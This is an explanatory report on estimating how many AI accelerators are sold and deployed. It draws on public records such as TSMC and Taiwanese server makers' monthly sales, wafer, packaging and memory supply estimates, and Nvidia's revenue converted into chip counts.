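# Tracking AI hardware deployment through public and blockchain records

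## From chip order to working data centre: what can be measured and when

Artificial intelligence companies train and run their models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. The exact number is unknown because designers seldom publish exact unit sales and buyers rarely say how many chips they run. However, those who make the chips, carry them across borders, house them and supply them with electricity file accounts, customs declarations, permit applications and requests for power. Analysts use such public records to work out how much hardware AI companies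 already have and how much they will soon switch on.

Forecasters of AI progress want these estimates because computing capacity is one of the main inputs to new models. Grid planners need to know which requests for electricity will become real demand, and investors want early signs of a supplier's sales. Export-control officials look for restricted chips that have reached China. Epoch AI's overview puts the capacity smuggled there by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the width of that range shows how poor the evidence is. Economists are also interested, and the Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on computing clusters alongside figures for AI-related imports.

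Companies seldom explain why they don't disclose chip sales or purchases, but there are plausible commercial reasons. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia counts all the major cloud providers among its customers and lists Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft among its competitors because they design their own chips. A breakdown of sales by customer would therefore show each of them what its rivals had bought. A buyer that published its chip count might also weaken its position in negotiations over scarce chips and power. AI developers are no more open about their hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a study by Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of models, looked for the training hardware of the 4,000 most-downloaded models as of May 2026. It notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is widely reported to have trained on Huawei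 chips but has not disclosed this in its model documentation.

### Chips, H100-equivalents and power

A bare count of chips can mislead, since one accelerator may do several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was in widest use in 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

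Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) using their peak rates for operations on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100e. Computing capacity can therefore grow at a considerably different rate from chip shipments. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the rise in computing capacity at 100% because the newer chips are more powerful.

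H100e is based on peak performance from specification sheets, but real work also depends on how fast a chip can reach its memory and exchange data with other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. H100e is therefore a reasonable measure of how much hardware exists, but a much rougher measure of what that hardware can produce.

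Electricity is another measure of a data centre. A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Its server also needs power for ordinary processors and networking, and the building needs more for cooling. IT power is the supply available to the computers alone. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that no power was used for cooling or lost. For 96 large AI data centres, Epoch AI estimates 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts in total, a PUE of about 1.3.

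These figures allow a rough conversion from power to chips. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole site draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators, or about 2,000 watts for each 1,000-watt chip. A site with a total supply of 100 megawatts could therefore hold about 50,000 such chips. An analyst who mistook the 100 megawatts for IT power would overstate the count by about 30%. Converting the chip count to H100e requires knowing which chips the site uses. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and an estimated 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, has 9% less power but 36% more computing capacity.

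### The path of one accelerator

Suppose a cloud company orders a rack of Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia owns no chip factories and buys each step of production from others. A foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), prints the processors on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. TSMC joins dies and memory in one package using a process called CoWoS. The finished packages are mounted on circuit boards, the boards are installed in servers, and the servers are installed in racks. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes this sequence in detail. Contract server makers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron do much of this assembly, mostly in Asia. The rack then crosses a border to the buyer's site, where it waits for a place in a hall with power and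 cooling.

Each stage produces a public record of some kind, though few of the records count accelerators directly.

| Stage | Public record | What the record measures |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Purchase commitments in company accounts | Money promised to suppliers |
| Wafer | The foundry's sales and capacity reports | Revenue or wafers, for chips of many kinds |
| Packaging with memory | Reports from packaging and memory makers | Revenue or packaging capacity |
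| Server assembly | Server makers' sales reports | Revenue from servers and other products |
| Border crossing | Customs statistics | Value, and sometimes weight or units, under a customs code |
| Delivery | Accounts of the designer and the buyer | Sales and capital spending |
| Installation in a powered hall | Permits, satellite images, grid and utility filings | Buildings, cooling plant, generators and megawatts |
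| Use | Rental prices, company statements, some blockchain entries | Price or activity, for part of the market |

Blockchain entries appear in the last row because some networks that rent out accelerators record machines or payments on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read.

The table simplifies the order of events in two ways. A data centre's owner may apply for permits and a grid connection long before anyone orders the chips that will go inside. The chip designer may also record a sale well before the final buyer receives anything, because Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors as well as cloud companies.

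Orders come earliest in the life of a chip, but they are hard to interpret. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a wider total of $540 billion, which includes commitments to customers. Both totals are in dollars and don't show how many chips were ordered. Some of the increase in commitments could also come from earlier ordering rather than higher output, since Nvidia says in its annual report that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel further ahead than it used to.

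### What counts as deployment

News reports use "deployed" for hardware in different states. An accelerator is sold when the designer has booked the revenue, delivered when it has reached the buyer, installed when technicians have mounted and connected it, energised when it has a power supply and approval to draw from it, and in use when it is running someone's work. When Nvidia announced in November 2026 that its new Vera Rubin racks had shipped, it was describing deliveries. Epoch AI likewise aims to count chips ready for installation in its sales database, whether or not a data centre has brought them online.

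Here, an accelerator counts as deployed when it is installed, powered and able to run work, even if it is idle. Chips in a warehouse or in a finished rack still waiting for electricity do not count. The definition leaves out actual use because owners can switch workloads on and off by the hour and outsiders can seldom observe them. Power readings would not settle the matter either, since large AI data centres draw on average only 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

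The gap between delivery and operation has a large effect on totals. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity sold or delivered worldwide at more than 15 million H100e. Deployed capacity at that time must have been smaller, because some chips were still in transit, in storage or awaiting power. The total also includes chips that owners have since retired, although Epoch AI expects retirements to make little difference because sales are growing so fast.

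Most leading AI developers rent the chips they train on from cloud companies rather than owning them, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), so evidence that chips have been deployed does not show who benefits from them. Epoch AI therefore estimates the computing capacity that developers use in a separate dataset, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The distinction between owning and using chips also matters for export controls. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates cover chips that physically entered China and exclude those that Chinese customers rent abroad, a practice that US rules generally permit.

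### Leading indicators and net lead

Economists have long classified statistics by timing, with a leading indicator tending to move before the thing it helps to predict, a coincident indicator moving with it, and a lagging indicator moving after it. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) classifies each candidate by comparing its peaks and troughs with those of a reference series, in this case gross domestic product. A candidate is coincident if its turning points fall within two months before or after those of the reference, and leading if it typically turns more than two months earlier. The leading indicators include an "early stage" group, such as new orders and construction approvals, which corresponds closely to records of chip orders and data-centre permits.

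For accelerators the reference is deployment, and peaks and troughs are of little help because the total has mostly gone up. It is more useful to follow a particular batch of hardware and ask how long before its deployment the public could have learned of it. That interval is the net lead:

net lead = deployment date − publication date

Net lead also equals the time from the recorded event to deployment minus the time from the event to publication. A record of an early event can therefore have no net lead. Suppose a company orders a batch of accelerators on 10 January 2027, and they begin work on 1 September, 234 days later. The company first mentions the order in an annual report published on 20 September, 253 days after signing. The net lead is 234 − 253, or minus 19 days, so the report is of no use as a forecast. The server maker ships the racks on 30 June, 63 days before they start work,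 and publishes its monthly sales on 10 July, 10 days after shipping. The sales report has a net lead of 63 − 10, or 53 days, although it records a much later event.

Nvidia published the results for its quarter ending 25 October 2026 on 17 November, 23 days after the quarter closed. For a chip sold at the start of that quarter, in late July, about 16 weeks passed between the sale and the published results. If the buyer had the chip working sooner than that, the accounts gave no advance notice of its deployment, even though the sale came first. The same record may therefore be a leading indicator for hardware that waits months for electricity and a lagging one for hardware that goes straight into a finished hall.

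### Five tests for a record

The criteria for choosing economic indicators are a good starting point for judging these records. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) lists six that the US National Bureau of Economic Research applied, including economic importance, accuracy of measurement, consistent timing and prompt publication. For AI hardware records, five tests cover most of the possible problems.

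Net lead comes first. Both its typical length and its spread matter, because a record that runs six months ahead in one case and not at all in the next is a weak basis for a forecast. Promptness counted for only 10% of the score in the 1967 scheme that Zarnowitz describes. It deserves more weight here because the computing capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that pace, a figure three months old understates the current rate by about a fifth.

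Coverage is the share of all deployment that a record can capture. The Federal Reserve treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems in a country that publishes little. Wider coverage often takes longer to achieve. *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators* (McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz, 2003) describes how the US leading index published in March used to cover January, because three of its ten components arrived late. By forecasting those three, the publisher could issue the February figure in March, and the new index predicted the economy better than the old one. An analyst of AI hardware faces a similar choice between waiting for a missing record and estimating it.

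A record also needs to be specific to AI. TSMC makes smartphone chips as well as accelerators, and memory companies also make chips for phones, cars and games consoles, so their total sales can rise for reasons unrelated to data centres. A planning application that names an AI data centre is far more specific, even if it leaves out the number of chips.

The fourth test is whether an indicator is revised after publication. Many of the economic series that Zarnowitz examined went through one to four monthly revisions after their first release, whereas share prices had none. A forecast should be judged on the figures available when it was made, because later corrections can make an indicator look better than it was for anyone relying on it at the time.

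The last test is how easily an interested party can inflate the record. Zarnowitz mentions concealment and falsification as possible sources of error in economic data, and there are strong incentives for both in AI hardware. A developer seeking investors or a place in the queue for electricity may announce more capacity than it will build, while a smuggler has reason to hide a shipment. The choice of unit can also inflate a figure. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI points out that Huang counted the two dies in each package separately, so the usual count would be three million accelerators.

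## Monthly sales and capacity reports from chip, memory and server makers

The earliest regular figures on AI hardware come from Taiwan, where public companies must report their sales every month under Article 36 of the Securities and Exchange Act. The Financial Supervisory Commission's list of filing duties, *公開發行公司應公告或向本會申報事項一覽表*, gives the deadline as the 10th of the following month. In most other countries companies report quarterly, as the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do. Taiwan's rule is useful for tracking AI because it covers TSMC, which makes the processors in Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators, and the server makers Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn.

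The reports are very short. On 9 January 2026, TSMC (2026) announced sales of NT$335.0 billion (New Taiwan dollars) for December 2025. It also gave the change from the previous month and from a year earlier, and the total for the year to date. It did not break sales down by customer, product or manufacturing process.

The latest figures show rapid growth at all five companies. TSMC's figures come from EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026), and Foxconn's from DIGITIMES's *AI仍強勁！ 鴻海累計1~11月營收破新台幣10兆大關* (2026). Those for the other three come from 黃's Taiwanese news report, *廣達10月營收年增翻倍！前10月突破3.3兆元 緯創緊追在後* (2026).

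| Company | Period | Sales (NT$ billion) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | October 2026 | 587 | +60% |
| Foxconn | November 2026 | 1,260 | +49% |
| Quanta | October 2026 | 353 | +104% |
| Wistron | October 2026 | 403 | +118% |
| Wiwynn | July–September 2026 | 435 | +63% |

Wiwynn is a subsidiary of Wistron, whose consolidated sales already include Wiwynn's, so adding the two would count the same servers twice.

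Monthly sales growth is erratic, and three-month totals give a steadier measure. TSMC's *2026年每月營業額報告* (2026), a table of unaudited monthly sales, shows growth on a year earlier of 17.5% in April and 67.9% in June. Much of that jump came from a weak June in 2025, since the same growth rates imply that sales fell by about 18% between May and June that year. TSMC's quarterly sales grew by about 36% in the second quarter of 2026 and 51% in the third.

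### From TSMC's revenue to wafers

Estimating the number of accelerators requires figures for physical quantities rather than money. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset covers three scarce inputs for every quarter of 2024 and 2025: advanced logic wafers (which carry the processors), CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. For each input, it estimates the world's supply and the share that went into accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

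The wafer estimate starts with TSMC's revenue by process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "3 nm" or "5 nm", and wafers from newer nodes cost more. TSMC gives each node's share of wafer revenue in its quarterly results, which allows a simple division:

wafers = revenue from the node ÷ price per wafer

In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nm wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at Epoch AI's central price of $20,000 each. It earned another $10.08 billion from the 5-nm family, or 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each. The researchers divide both counts by 0.9 because they assume TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes.

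The result depends heavily on the wafer price, which TSMC does not publish. Epoch AI's range for a 3-nm wafer is $17,000 to $22,000, so the same revenue could mean 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the quarter's 3-nm shipments at 385,000, about 4% below Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI's figures for the first three quarters of 2025 also exceeded SemiAnalysis's, by 13%, 6% and 11%.

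Epoch AI attributes the gap to probably having used one price throughout. The average price changes as customers switch between versions of the 3-nm process and as contracts change. If SemiAnalysis's counts are right, the average was about $22,700 in the first quarter and $20,800 in the fourth. The gap is too small to change the overall picture, but an analyst comparing one quarter with the next could mistake a change in price for a change in output.

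That problem has grown in 2026. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was NT$1,494 billion, and 3-nm chips brought in 33% of its wafer revenue (황, 2026). If a US dollar was worth NT$31.8 and wafers made up 85% of revenue, roughly their share in late 2025, TSMC earned about $13.2 billion from 3-nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that would be 660,000 wafers, or 220,000 a month. But TechNode (2026) cites supply-chain sources who put 3-nm capacity at only 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter.

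The same sources expected TSMC to raise 3-nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. A price of $23,000 would reduce the estimate to about 190,000 wafers a month, still above the reported capacity, so the 2025 price no longer gives a credible wafer count. New production lines may explain some of the difference, and the average price may already have exceeded $20,000 before the increase.

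Estimating accelerator output from wafer output also requires knowing how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of those work, and how many survive packaging. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that 109,000 3-nm wafers would be enough for about 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7s. An estimate that assumes the wrong chip can therefore be off by a factor of two.

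### Packaging and memory

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from industry reports and interpolates linearly between them. Reported capacity was 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. These are packaging wafers, which carry finished dies and memory and are separate from the logic wafers. The midpoints are 37,500 and 70,000, so monthly capacity rose by about 2,700 wafers each month. It would have reached 66,000 by mid-November 2025, which gives about 198,000 wafers for the fourth quarter.

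A straight line hides any sudden expansion or delay, and capacity is only an upper limit on output. Still, the annual totals agree fairly well with other analysts' estimates. Epoch AI calculates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while the bank JP Morgan puts the figure at 52,000. Their estimates for Google's TPUs are further apart, at 81,000 and 96,000, possibly because JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's orders, including chips for other customers. Some of the agreement may come from shared sources. For example, the industry site SemiWiki supplied several of the capacity figures and is also one of the outside sources used as a check.

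For memory, the calculation scales up from one supplier to the whole market:

world HBM revenue = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the HBM market

SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40% of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory to which HBM belongs, in the fourth quarter of 2024. Multiplying its DRAM revenue by 0.4 gives its HBM revenue, and dividing that by its share of the HBM market, which Epoch AI takes from Counterpoint Research, gives worldwide HBM revenue. Micron's occasional disclosures allow the same calculation, but the result is sensitive to the market share used. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for a quarter in mid-2025, which would imply a world market of almost $10 billion if its share was 20%, but less than $8 billion if it was 25%.

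The quarterly estimates rise from $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.2 billion in the fourth. They total about $35 billion, which matches Micron's figure for the year's market. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual totals than in the estimate for any single quarter.

Comparing supply with use can also reveal buyers outside the four companies. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the four companies' estimated use did not account for about $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36% of the estimated market. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about seven million stacks that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. In the next quarter, the unexplained amount fell to about $940 million. This pattern fits the reports of stockpiling, but the unexplained amount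 also includes idle stock and errors in the model.

The three components differ greatly in how much of the supply goes to AI:

| Component | Basis of the supply estimate | Share used by the four designers, 2025 | Assumed time before the accelerator is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3 and 5 nm) | TSMC's revenue by node ÷ wafer price | about 10% | 10 weeks (8–14) |
| CoWoS packaging | Year-end capacity reports | about 87% | 8 weeks (6–10) |
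| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers' revenue ÷ market share | about 90% | 8 weeks (8–16) |

CoWoS and HBM are therefore far more specific to AI than logic wafers were in 2025. Logic wafers are becoming more specific to AI as accelerators move to the 3-nm node. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, because they exclude the 5-nm family and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. AI's share is still clearly rising, so 3-nm revenue should become a better guide to AI hardware.

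An accelerator needs logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits production. In early 2025 that was CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, of which the four designers used 99%. Their share fell to about 84% by the end of the year as TSMC expanded, while their share of HBM reached 97%. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered 3-nm wafers the main constraint. Multiplying CoWoS capacity by a fixed number of chips would by then have overestimated production, because it would have counted packaging lines that had no wafers to fill them. TSMC is also no longer the only source of advanced packaging. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some chips, and Google and Amazon are adopting an Intel alternative to CoWoS.

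### How far ahead the figures run

TSMC published its October 2026 sales on 10 November, when a wafer finished on 15 October was 26 days old. If the accelerator is sold ten weeks after the wafer is finished, the sale falls on 24 December, 44 days after publication. Epoch AI's range for this lag is eight to fourteen weeks, which would put the sale 30 to 72 days after publication.

Net lead runs to deployment rather than to the sale, so with the ten-week lag the calculation is:

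net lead = 44 days + time from the accelerator's sale to its deployment

If building, shipping and installing the server took another 60 days, the net lead would be 104 days, or about 15 weeks. The second term varies much more than the first, because some accelerators wait months for a building or a power supply. Others sit in the designer's stock before sale, which lengthens the first term too.

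The breakdown by node arrives much later than the monthly total. TSMC released its results for July to September on 15 October, 61 days after the middle of the quarter. An accelerator made from a wafer finished in mid-August would be sold only nine days after that release, and accelerators made from wafers finished at the start of July would already have been sold for about five weeks. The monthly total is therefore early but mixes AI with everything else TSMC makes, while the breakdown by node is more specific but gives little or no advance notice of sales.

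Server makers are closer to the end of the supply chain. Foxconn published its November sales on 5 December, so a rack that left the factory on 15 November and started running within 20 days was already in use when the figure appeared.

### What distorts monthly sales

Phones and personal computers are the largest source of confusion. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nm wafers in 2025 than the four accelerator designers combined. TSMC's sales rose 14.7% from September to October 2026, which 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, attributed to the new iPhone season as well as demand for AI chips. Analysts had given a similar explanation for the September figure, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026).

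A chipmaker's total sales can also understate growth in AI chip production because they include other products. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that spending on logic wafers and CoWoS packaging for the four designers' accelerators rose about 115%, from $7.1 billion in 2024 to $15.3 billion in 2025, while TSMC's total sales grew 31.6%.

Server makers' sales figures also mix AI hardware with other products. Cloud and networking products brought in 54% of Foxconn's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Hon Hai Posts Record Quarterly Profit as Cloud and Networking Lead Sales*, 2026). The company's sales rose by 12.7% in October. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn October revenue tops NT$1.3T on consumer and AI demand*, lists consumer products, computers, components and higher shipment prices among the causes.

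Shipment figures sometimes help to separate server sales from laptop sales. Quanta reports its laptop shipments, which fell from 4.2 million in September to 2.7 million in October, yet its total sales rose by 8.6%. Unless laptops became much more expensive, sales of its other products, chiefly servers, must have grown by more than 8.6%.

Higher prices increase sales revenue just as higher output does. If TSMC raised the price of every 3-nm wafer by 15% and shipped the same number, its 3-nm revenue would rise by 15% with no additional accelerators. Price increases can also pass down the supply chain, since a server maker that pays more for memory may charge more for the finished server.

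Exchange rates add a smaller error. TSMC forecasts its revenue in US dollars but reports monthly sales in New Taiwan dollars. Its forecast for the last quarter of 2026 assumed NT$31.8 to the US dollar, while EconoTimes converted October sales at about NT$32.95. For wafers priced in US dollars, that difference raises reported sales by 3.6%. Converting each month's sales at that month's average rate removes most of this error.

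Product changeovers are harder to correct for. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors on a process in the 5-nm family and its newer Rubin processors on a 3-nm one. As production shifts from one to the other, 3-nm revenue rises even if the number of accelerators stays the same. Newer chips also have more memory, with 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's B300 against 80 in the H100. In 2025 the value of the HBM Nvidia used nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while its use of CoWoS wafers only doubled, so memory revenue alone would have exaggerated the growth in chip numbers.

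A server maker's reported sales depend heavily on who buys the accelerators. Suppose a rack contains $3 million of accelerators, and everything else, including assembly, costs $1 million. A server maker that buys the accelerators and sells the complete rack records $4 million in sales. If the customer buys the accelerators and supplies them for assembly, the server maker may record only $1 million for the same work. If a customer switched between these arrangements, the server maker's reported sales to that customer would change fourfold even if the number of racks stayed the same.

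Monthly totals don't show which arrangement applies, but profit margins can help. Gross margin is the share of sales left after paying for parts and production. It was 5.0% at Quanta and 5.7% at Wistron in the second quarter of 2026, and 8.9% at Wiwynn in the third, according to 黃. Margins this low suggest that these companies' sales include a lot of expensive hardware on which they make little profit. If a company's margin suddenly rose while its sales fell, that could mean its customers had begun to supply their own chips. But companies report margins only quarterly, so the monthly sales figure could be misleading for some time before anyone could correct it.

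### Do monthly sales predict anything?

There is good evidence that investors treat these reports as news. *Impact of Monthly Revenue Announcement to Investment Strategy* (Shen, 2015), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, examined 18,782 monthly announcements by listed companies in 2013 and 2014. Shen collected the date of each announcement because earlier studies had often lacked the actual dates or used small samples. Better sales news went with higher abnormal returns, meaning the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements do not explain. Investors reacted more sharply to bad news than to good.

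The sample covers companies of every kind, and the outcome measured is share price rather than later hardware volume. Share prices can move after a sales report that contains little information about accelerators, for instance when phone orders are unexpectedly strong. The results support the view that monthly sales contain new information, but they give no error rate for forecasts of accelerator sales or of spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies.

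Epoch AI's dataset cannot fill that gap by itself. Its estimates of component use take the number of accelerators sold and shift it eight or ten weeks earlier, so component use will appear to lead accelerator sales by about that much regardless of when the components were actually used. The supply estimates avoid this circularity because they rely on TSMC's revenue, capacity reports and memory makers' disclosures. But they cover only eight quarters, and nearly everything grew during that period, so almost any rising series would have seemed to predict accelerator sales. A more demanding test would be to check whether a forecast using TSMC's monthly sales, as first published, was more accurate than one that simply extended the recent growth in accelerator sales.

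## Chip designers' accounts and the number of accelerators sold

TSMC and the server makers sell to many industries, whereas a chip designer's accounts include the revenue from accelerators themselves. Nvidia, the largest designer, reports that revenue every quarter, and its executives tell investors which chips brought most of it in. To turn revenue into a number of chips, analysts divide:

accelerators sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ revenue per chip

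Epoch AI uses this calculation for Nvidia and AMD in its AI Chip Sales model. Most other designers publish less, so estimates for their chips need more assumptions.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment, so Epoch AI starts with the part that Nvidia calls compute, which has made up 80–85% of data-centre revenue in recent years. Software and cloud services contributed $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99% of the compute total.

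In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), for example, the finance chief, Colette Kress, reported data-centre revenue of $51 billion for the quarter to October 2025, including $8.2 billion from networking, which left about $43 billion for compute. Kress put revenue from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, at about $2 billion, so nearly all the rest came from the newer Blackwell generation. Systems with the B300 chip accounted for roughly two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, and those with the older B200 for most of the remainder.

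The last step needs prices. Epoch AI's ranges are $38,000–49,000 for a B300 and $33,000–42,000 for a B200. Prices near the middle give about a million Blackwell chips for the quarter:

| Chip | Revenue | Assumed price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $27.3 billion | $43,000 | 635,000 |
| B200 | $13.7 billion | $37,000 | 370,000 |
| Hopper | $2 billion | $25,600 | 78,000 |

At the low end of both Blackwell ranges, the same revenue would mean 1.13 million Blackwell chips, and at the high end 880,000.

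Price is the least reliable input because Nvidia publishes no price list and many of its chips reach buyers inside racks and servers with other parts. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of 72 B200s costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Only part of the rack price counts as compute revenue, because Nvidia books some of it under networking and receives nothing for the ordinary components when another company builds the rack.

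### Nvidia's own counts as a check

In late 2025 Huang gave an unusually direct figure. Through October, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI's own estimate of Hopper revenue, which multiplies each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's share of it, comes to about $126 billion. The number of chips then depends on the price:

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

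$126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5.0 million chips

Huang's average price therefore doesn't fit both his chip count and the modelled revenue. Epoch AI thinks a price near $30,000 is more likely, because it implies 4.2 million chips, which would round to Huang's 4 million, while his own price implies 5 million. Server parts could explain some of the extra revenue, as could the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that the model doesn't count separately. But one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, far short of the $26 billion difference.

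With separate prices for each year, the full model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with Huang's 4 million. It gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below Huang's 3 million. The Blackwell error is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's Hopper count.

If Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are too high, the error could be small. At mid-range prices, the modelled chips would have brought in about $100 billion, an average of $39,000 each. If 3 million chips brought in the same revenue, the average would be $33,000, which is close to the bottom of the B200 range. Sales of cheaper Blackwell versions would also lower the average.

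The model may also assign some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Its 0.3 million surplus Hopper chips represent about $9 billion. Moving that revenue to Blackwell would add about 220,000 chips and close roughly half of the gap. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since Huang counted 6 million dies and the model's total is 5.1 million.

The calculation has become harder in 2026 because the tables in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* divide data-centre revenue by type of customer and don't separate compute from networking. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Compute was about $91 billion of that if networking made up 15%, and about $86 billion if networking made up 20%.

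The unknown prices of the newest chips are a bigger problem. Shilov puts the first quarter of Vera Rubin revenue at $20 billion, but Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price. At $50,000 per GPU, $20 billion would mean 400,000 GPUs, and at $100,000 only 200,000. The higher price is conceivable for future equipment. Nvidia expects each generation of hardware at a planned site in Ohio to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150–200 billion, or $100,000–133,000 per GPU. These figures are for complete systems that will arrive from fiscal 2029, so they probably overstate the price of a Rubin chip today. Even so, an analyst who kept using Blackwell prices for later generations could overstate the number of chips two- or threefold.

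### Designers that disclose less

For most chips, Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium.

| Designer | Starting point | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Compute revenue and estimated prices | Highest confidence |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue and an estimated share for accelerators | 90% intervals |
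| Google | Broadcom's AI revenue and a model of chip costs | 90% intervals |
| Amazon | The company's own Trainium2 total | Lowest confidence overall; about 10% on the Trainium2 total |
| Huawei | Counts by outside analysts | 450,000–620,000 H100e sold in 2025 |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from the annual report | No interval for units; computing capacity less certain |

AMD reports revenue from accelerators and ordinary server processors together. It said accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI has to guess their share in most quarters. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's range of 25–40% implies accelerator revenue of $0.8–1.3 billion. That range is wide even before accounting for uncertainty about price.

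Google's TPUs don't appear in Google's accounts as a separate purchase, so the estimate starts with Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom's AI chips brought in about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, and it said that custom accelerators made up 65% of such revenue in one quarter. Applied to the whole year, that share gives $13 billion, of which Google probably paid about $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates what each TPU costs to make, from the price of its processor die, memory, packaging and smaller parts, and adds Broadcom's profit:

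price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make, Google would pay $10,000 for it at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and about $14,300 at 65%. All three margins are within Epoch AI's range, and Google would get 30% fewer chips for the same spending at 65% than at 50%. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price are between $8,000 and $13,000.

The mix of models affects the count even more. The smaller TPUv6e costs Google about $4,100, so $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of them but only 1 million TPUv7s. Epoch AI infers the mix from launch dates, press reports and conversations with experts. TPU production tends to switch quickly from one model to the next, so misdating a switch by a few months could noticeably change a quarter's count.

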